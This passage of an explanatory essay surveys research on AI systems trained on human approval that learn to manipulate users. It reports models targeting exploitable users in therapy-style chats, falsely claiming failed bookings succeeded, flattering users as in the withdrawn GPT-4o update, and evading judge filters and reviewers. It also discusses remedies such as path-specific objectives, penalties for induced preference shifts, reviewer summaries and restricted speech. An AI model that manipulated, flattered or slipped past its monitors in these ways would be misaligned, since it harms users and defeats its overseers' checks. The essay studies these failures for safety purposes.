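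Two other versions removed the background notes to test what the model could learn from the conversation alone. When the user's first message gave only faint clues, the model had difficulty telling the groups apart in a single turn but not in two. When the first messages were identical, the model had to rely on the user's replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. Half the users in these versions were exploitable, so the model had more to gain from guessing than if such users had been rare.

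This supports part of Hofstätter's argument, because an extra turn gave the model a chance to find out whom it could exploit, which it couldn't have done by submitting finished work to an unknown rater. But the experiments don't show that the risk keeps growing as conversations get longer. When the researchers trained over as many as ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

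### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them when they are wrong). A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the model had become safer.

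The tests also missed most of the harm when the model didn't get this extra training. After training in which 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored about the same as before. It behaved badly only when the conversation included signs that the user was exploitable, and the tests didn't include those signs.

The other safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit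 New York in such weather.

The judge missed many of these subtler replies. In therapy conversations and the political setting, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline conversations the judge let through. Suppose a filter in the kitchen removes every lie about lasagne but keeps exaggerations. If exaggerations get better ratings than plain remarks, the AI can learn to exaggerate more and more until it is lying.

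The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it. The model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes misread her situation to do so. It had not reasoned in writing during training, so this distortion came from rewards for its replies alone. A developer who looked only for openly stated bad intentions would rarely have found them. The written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

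Filters may work better than the failures of 2024 suggest. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a task in which a model could earn reward by agreeing with users who were wrong. A better-designed judge reduced this behaviour to its baseline level. However, agreement with a false answer is easier to notice than a subtle attempt to put someone off a trip.

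Researchers have also tested for manipulation directly. *CogManip* (2026) examined 13 models in 1,000 conversations, looking for 15 manipulative strategies. The simulated users had particular psychological vulnerabilities, which should help to expose a model that targets vulnerable people. The test might still miss a model that chooses its targets by an unrelated trait, such as favourite colour. These experiments test existing models rather than training them on approval, so they don't show what caused any manipulation they find.

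### Approval from real users

Meta tried training its chatbot on users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, a reaction users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chat model to be helpful and safe, with different weights on earning hearts, and tested each on at least a million user messages.

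| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye unprompted, because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

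Both models trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model that wasn't. Some of these questions were probably pleasantries, such as asking how else it could help, rather than attempts to find out what the user wanted. Still, how much an AI asks depends partly on its training, and one trained to win immediate approval may use conversation to charm users instead of asking them questions.

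OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy.

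Before release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the release decision, so the user trial was likely to miss flawed behaviour that users liked.

The episode is evidence that training on approval can produce an AI that seeks approval, but not that the AI changed what anyone wanted, because people may already have liked flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for a version of the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from them.

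In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people later regret. But an assistant trained for long-term satisfaction can also gain by changing what satisfies people, as Alice's assistant did in the fast-food example.

Anthropic's data bear more directly on whether these systems change users' values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, the AI declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" and told her what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to her. Severe cases of any kind were rare. The most common kind, a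 severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably correct for this, and sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on either the ratings or the reward model's scores could therefore encourage an AI to make people's value judgements for them.

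However, Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. Someone who asks an AI to judge her partner may already share its opinion, or may ignore the answer. The researchers also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. They found some users who had sent messages written by the AI and later regretted it, and one common complaint was "it wasn't me". Those users had acted against their values, which suggests that they still held those values.

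### Training models to ask questions

Rating each reply separately gives an AI little reason to ask what the person wants, because a question doesn't complete the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. Their system simulates the next few turns several times and averages the score of the resulting conversations:

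score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures how well the final result matches a stored goal. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows, up to a limit of 1. A language model rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred a reply with complete but incorrect code to one that asked what she needed. The preference reversed when the judgment included the next two or three turns, because her answers led to working code.

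During training, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given a goal, such as writing a particular article. This resembles an assistance game with fixed preferences, so the AI can't raise its task success by persuading the simulated user to adopt a different goal. The interactivity term in the reward gives less protection against manipulation, because an engaging conversation earns points even if the article is poor.

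The training improved the model's results on tasks with simulated users. In document writing, its interactivity score rose from 0.46 to 0.92, and on hard mathematics problems its accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%. On a task it hadn't trained on, the model asked questions for 53% of ambiguous queries, up from 16% before training. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, and it answered 72% of clear queries directly, down from 90%.

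These results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes several possible faults, such as approving broken work or stating every requirement in the first two messages, which leaves the AI little to ask about. A simulator may also treat a person's reaction to one assistant as a permanent trait, for example by portraying someone as always dissatisfied because she once used a bad assistant. This fault is especially serious for research on preference change because it hides the assistant's influence by treating its effect on the user as part of the user's character.

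Wu and colleagues also tested their model with 201 real people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Their model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". The model's questions may have helped that person discover what they already wanted to write, or may have given that person a new aim.

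The main results are ratings and times, which can't distinguish these possibilities. But participants had answered short questions about their topic before they used the assistant. Researchers could ask such questions again after the conversation and a few weeks later, and compare how much the answers changed with how much they changed for people who wrote alone.

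## Ways to limit influence, and what they cost

The simplest way to keep an AI from persuading a diner to choose lasagne is to stop it from talking to her. Other remedies remove live feedback, stop rewarding the AI for pleasing her, or prevent it from acting at all. All of them have drawbacks for the diner, and some still leave her preferences open to change.

### What is lost by talking less

Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning can be written as an assistance game. They also argued that assistance has advantages over asking every question first. An assistant can begin with work that suits every possible answer, such as heating the oven. It can learn from what the person does in the meantime and ask only when the answer matters.

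*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this last idea into an assistance game played through conversation. The game penalizes the assistant for making the user read a question or write an answer, and for giving the wrong help. The user can set these penalties herself.

Suppose answering "Pizza or lasagne?" lowers the diner's score by 0.2 points, and let p be the AI's probability that she is a pizza lover. If the AI would otherwise cook lasagne, a truthful answer gains a pizza lover 1.3 points, because she gets a dinner worth 7 instead of 5.7. If it would otherwise cook pizza, a truthful answer gains a lasagne lover 5.3 points. The expected gain from asking is therefore the smaller of 1.3p and 5.3(1 − p). This exceeds 0.2 when p is between about 15% and 96%, so the AI should ask only in that range.

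An AI that can choose when to ask may say less than one that has to settle everything beforehand, and so have fewer chances to influence the person. But the AI is penalized only for effort and mistakes, so a question that changes what the person wants carries no extra penalty.

Continued feedback also means that an annotator could mark down behaviour that exploits the reward model as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues tested training without such feedback. They took reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a model that was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their scores from the reward model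 kept rising while their real scores collapsed.

However, in most of these experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's true score, and no agent could change how that program ranked them. A diner who keeps ranking dinners can also catch an AI that exploits errors in the reward model, but each new batch may change her preferences a little. Freezing the reward model protects her from that influence, but her rankings can then no longer correct the errors the AI exploits.

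### Training a new agent after each round

Hofstätter's follow-up suggests a way to keep human feedback without giving the agent an incentive to influence the person who provides it. The idea draws on a procedure Anthropic described in 2022 for training a chat assistant in rounds. After each round of human comparisons, Anthropic trained a new model instead of continuing with the old one. Anthropic did this to get more data on high-scoring replies, but Hofstätter takes from it the general rule that once an agent has had a chance to influence someone, that person's feedback must not reward that agent.

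In the kitchen example, the first agent cooks a batch of dinners, the diner ranks them, and the designers use her rankings to train a second agent. The first agent's dinners may make her fonder of lasagne, but that change affects only the second agent's score, so the first agent has no incentive to change what she wants.

But her preferences can still change, even though no agent gains anything by changing them, and the next agent acts on the new preferences. Suppose each round raises the value she puts on a good lasagne by 0.5, just because she sees so much of it. After three rounds, the value has risen from 6 to 7.5, barely enough to make lasagne the better dish to attempt, so the next agent cooks it every night.

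The next agent may also pick up a method of influence, such as persuasive writing on plates, if a few plates in the first batch happened to have such writing on them.

New rounds of training may not undo the damage either. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences have become locked in may tell the designers again that she wants to stay as she is. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will rank them highly every time the designers ask. The designers could avoid this by collecting each round of rankings from people who have never used the earlier agents. That is practical for a chatbot with millions of users, but not for an assistant that has to learn one diner's tastes.

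The rule also stops working if the designers train several agents and keep the one that gets the best rankings in the next round, because an agent's influence on the diner then affects whether they keep it.

This remedy suits ranking, where the person judges finished work and the designers can wait for her verdict, but not an assistance game, where the AI has to respond to her during the task.

### Penalising predicted changes

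Another option is to predict how the AI would change a person's preferences and penalize it for those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Their predictions come from a neural network trained on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. Because nobody can observe the preferences behind those choices, the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network to find preferences that would explain each next choice. To predict a new recommender's effects, they let it show a list to a simulated user, use the network to predict her choice, add the choice to her history, and repeat.

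One method avoids having to define a good change in preferences by using two sets of preferences that can be trusted to some extent: the ones the user started with, and the ones she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. During training, each item she chooses earns points for its value under her current preferences and under each of these two sets, with equal weight.

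The table shows the points that different recommenders earned. The "short-sighted" one considered only the next choice, while the others planned ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
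| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users towards one narrow set of preferences. Users engaged with this recommender the most, but its choices had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30% that the paper describes as slight.

The researchers trained these recommenders on the simulated users' true behaviour, which no designer has for real people. When they trained with the network's predictions instead, the total was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network overestimated the total without the penalty, predicting 7.17, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

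That result is encouraging, but the researchers deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation. The network also needs a realistic rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for example through beliefs about the world.

Suppose a remark in the kitchen would make the diner value a lasagne dinner at 8.55, while the values at both reference points stay at 5.7 for lasagne and 7 for pizza. After the remark, lasagne would score 8.55 + 5.7 + 5.7 = 19.95. Keeping quiet and cooking pizza would score 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, so the AI keeps quiet. But if each reference point counted half as much, lasagne would score 14.25 and pizza 14, and the AI would make the remark if enough dinners followed.

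The penalty also rules out changes that she would welcome. Suppose she would value an exotic recipe at 12 after trying it, but both reference points put it at 3. Even if the AI never spoils it, the recipe scores 12 + 3 + 3 = 18, and she gets pizza again. The AI also has an incentive to keep her preferences close to the baseline, as Ward and colleagues warn.

Designers could use such a penalty in either arrangement, but it is harder to use when the AI talks. For wordless dinners, the network only has to predict the effects of a limited set of dishes, while for conversation it has to predict the effects of anything the AI might say. Recommender companies have records of what people clicked, but few comparable records exist of how remarks change what people want. Hofstätter worries that collecting them would mean exposing people to the manipulation that designers want to prevent.

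### Scoring the AI as if it had no influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead take the person's preferences out of the AI's calculation. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and if deliberate interference could easily harm it. A person's preferences fit this description, and her political beliefs may too.

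The method compares each action, a, with a default action, ā, such as saying nothing. Let Z be the delicate part, here the diner's preferences, and let U be the AI's total reward. The AI normally picks the action with the highest expected value of U when Z responds to that action. Under a path-specific objective, it instead maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is what her preferences would have been after the default action. Everything else responds to a as usual. If the AI praises lasagne and then cooks it, the diner may enjoy it enormously, but the AI gets only the 5.7 points that the dinner would have been worth to her without the remark. Pizza scores 7, so the remark gains it nothing.

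In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, and if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path.

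The second version shows how this method differs from penalising change, because the agent tries neither to move the person nor to put things back. Similarly, if a friend's cooking wins the diner over to lasagne, the AI has no reason to resist the change. If the designers use her present preferences as the starting point for each new decision, the AI will start to cook lasagne, whereas an AI always scored by her initial preferences would keep making pizza.

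Path-specific scoring doesn't stop preferences from changing by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and copies of the best recommenders periodically replaced the worst. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because an accurate recommender shows users more of what they already like, which strengthens their interest in it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

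A kitchen AI could have the same effect by cooking the diner's favourite dish every night. The method is therefore safe only if her preferences are stable. Hofstätter makes the same assumption about beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers can use an example to show that something is unstable, but that it is hard to prove something is stable.

Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they include only the person's preferences, the AI still gains by asking her a neutral question, because her answer helps it choose the right dinner without changing what she wants. If they also include her beliefs, the AI gets no credit for telling her that the oven is on fire, because its score is calculated as if she never heard the warning. Hofstätter doubts that anyone can separate the safe parts of a person's beliefs from the delicate ones, because they depend closely on each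 other.

When an interaction lasts more than one step, designers generally can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the person's preferences. They need a simulation of the person or further assumptions about how she changes.

Path-specific scoring could suit an assistance game because it still allows the AI and the person to talk. When an AI learns from rankings, designers can use a simple version in which they freeze a model of the person's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, but it works only if the AI had not influenced the person's rankings before the designers collected them.

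Even an AI that perfectly satisfied the preferences a person would have had without its influence could leave that person miserable. Derek, for example, would still want to be a poet if left alone, so the AI would still turn him into one.

### Reviewing a message before hearing it

Hofstätter's own proposal involves the person in the decision. He assumes that hearing how an argument changed someone is less persuasive than hearing the argument itself. For example, someone who learns that a friend's politics became more extreme after the friend read certain articles is unlikely to adopt the same views without reading the articles.

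The AI's message would first go to a separate model trained to summarise what the message is meant to make the listener believe or want. The diner might read, "This remark is intended to make you choose lasagne instead of pizza." She could then decide whether to hear it. Another version, from Hofstätter's first essay, would use a model of how preferences change to predict the message's effect, and a person would judge that predicted effect instead of a summary.

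This lets the diner apply her own standards. If she likes facts about health but doesn't want to know what other guests eat, she can accept the first kind of remark and refuse the second. It may also work better than a warning that comes with the message. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning made little difference, but those readers still saw the chatbot's pitch.

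Hofstätter reports no test of the idea, and it is hard to apply to short remarks. A summary of a long political article can leave out most of what makes the article persuasive. But if the AI is going to tell the diner that lasagne is healthier, an honest summary has to mention health, which may give her the whole message. A vaguer summary would reveal less, but then she couldn't tell what she was agreeing to hear.

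The AI could also learn to get past the reviewer. If only approved remarks can raise its score, training will favour remarks with innocent-looking summaries. Similarly, a filter used by Williams and colleagues removed false claims about failed bookings but missed gentler attempts to discourage people from booking. Ward and colleagues raise the same problem for helper systems that advise people on what feedback to give. The AI being judged has an incentive to deceive both the helper and the person, and the two systems might cooperate to manipulate her. Showing the reviewer the AI's internal workings could expose a hidden plan, but it would also give the AI an incentive to disguise those workings.

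Hofstätter estimates that reading the summaries would take about as long as judging the arguments, roughly doubling the time people spend. That may be acceptable when someone ranks a batch of finished replies. In a shared kitchen, the diner would have to interrupt the cooking to approve every remark. She might review only the remarks that the summarising model flagged as attempts to change her mind, but she would then depend on that model to spot them.

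### Acting only when every preference agrees

The remedies so far either try to prevent influence or ask someone to approve it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that allows influence if nobody the person could become would object to the outcome. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function she could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

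EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward she would expect from policy π if she judged all of it by θ. The ParetoUD rule searches for a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, which means that any other policy that is better by one reward function is worse by another.

The original diner values a pizza dinner at 7 and a lasagne dinner at 5.7. If the remark could change her, she might instead value them at 4.2 and 8.55. Suppose that when the AI does nothing, she makes herself pasta, which she values at 5 either way. Cooking pizza every night then fails the test, because she would prefer the pasta if her values changed.

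The AI can still make pizza on some nights and lasagne on others. If it makes pizza on a share q of nights, the possible later self rates the dinners 8.55 − 4.35q on average. This is at least 5 as long as q is no more than about 82%, so the AI can make pizza about four nights in five. On the fifth, it has to serve lasagne to satisfy preferences that the diner doesn't have and may never have. The rule does prevent the remark, because the remark takes a point off dinner by either set of values, and the same dinners without it are better by both.

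The rule becomes stricter when the diner is a better cook. If her own pasta is worth 6.7 by either set of values, the original diner accepts only mixtures with pizza on at least 77% of nights, and her possible later self accepts only those with pizza on at most 43%. No mixture satisfies both, so the AI must do nothing, even though tonight she would prefer its pizza to her own pasta.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing always passes the test, and that in some problems it is the only option that passes. The rule sensibly prevents Bob's AI from showing him conspiracy theories. But Diana's problem has the same numbers, so the rule also stops her AI trainer from getting her off the couch.

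In principle, the rule applies to both ranking and assistance games, but to use it, designers would have to know every preference the person could come to have, which nobody does. The rule may also be harder to satisfy when the AI can talk, because conversation could widen the range of preferences the person might develop, and each one adds a condition the AI's policy has to meet.

### Restricting what the AI can say

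Designers can avoid having to predict a person's preferences by limiting what the AI can say. They might write a short list of neutral questions, test the wording on other people, and let the AI choose only from that list. In the kitchen, it could ask "Pizza or lasagne?" but couldn't mention health or other guests. This fits an assistance game well, because the AI can still learn before it cooks. When the AI learns from rankings, the usual question is already fixed, but designers would also have to keep text out of the episodes the person ranks.

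If the AI could ask only neutral questions written in advance, it couldn't ask about anything its designers hadn't foreseen, such as a guest's nut allergy. It would also keep some influence through which question it chose and when it asked, and even neutral questions can make people less careful about checking the result. A stricter rule would ban speech altogether. The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues still learned a great deal from watching its partner, but someone who only stirs a sauce reveals much less than someone building a house.

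If the AI makes proposals that the person can accept or reject, it can suggest something new while leaving the decision to her. Zhu and colleagues found that the size of the proposals matters. In one of their simulations, an assistant had five attempts to guide a user along a branching path to the end of the branch she preferred. When large changes were hard to evaluate, their planner proposed smaller steps and succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the best simpler method. An assistant that already knew everything about the user succeeded 99% of the time. When large changes were easy to evaluate, the planner had no advantage.

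Smaller proposals are easier to check, which should help someone notice a change she doesn't want. However, a series of small changes can still leave her far from where she started. In Zhu and colleagues' formula for acceptance, the burden of evaluating a proposal and the gain from it both depend on the current state, and each accepted proposal becomes the new current state.

Suppose that lasagne is four steps away from pizza, through thicker crusts and extra layers, and that the diner values each step 1 point less than the one before, so that she values lasagne 4 points less than pizza. With the same settings as in the earlier example, she would accept a direct switch to lasagne about once in 163,000 attempts, but she would accept each small step 18% of the time. If the AI kept proposing the next step and nobody proposed going back, she would reach lasagne after about 22 proposals on average.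 She would end up with a dish she likes less, even though her preferences had not changed.

The assistant in the paper is not rewarded for doing this, because its score is the value of the final result to the user. The danger arises when an AI is rewarded for each accepted proposal or for a dish that is easier to cook. Designers could show her the original pizza beside each new proposal, so that she can see how much has changed. That wouldn't help if she had come to prefer each new version. Zhu and colleagues did not test this because their simulated users had fixed preferences.
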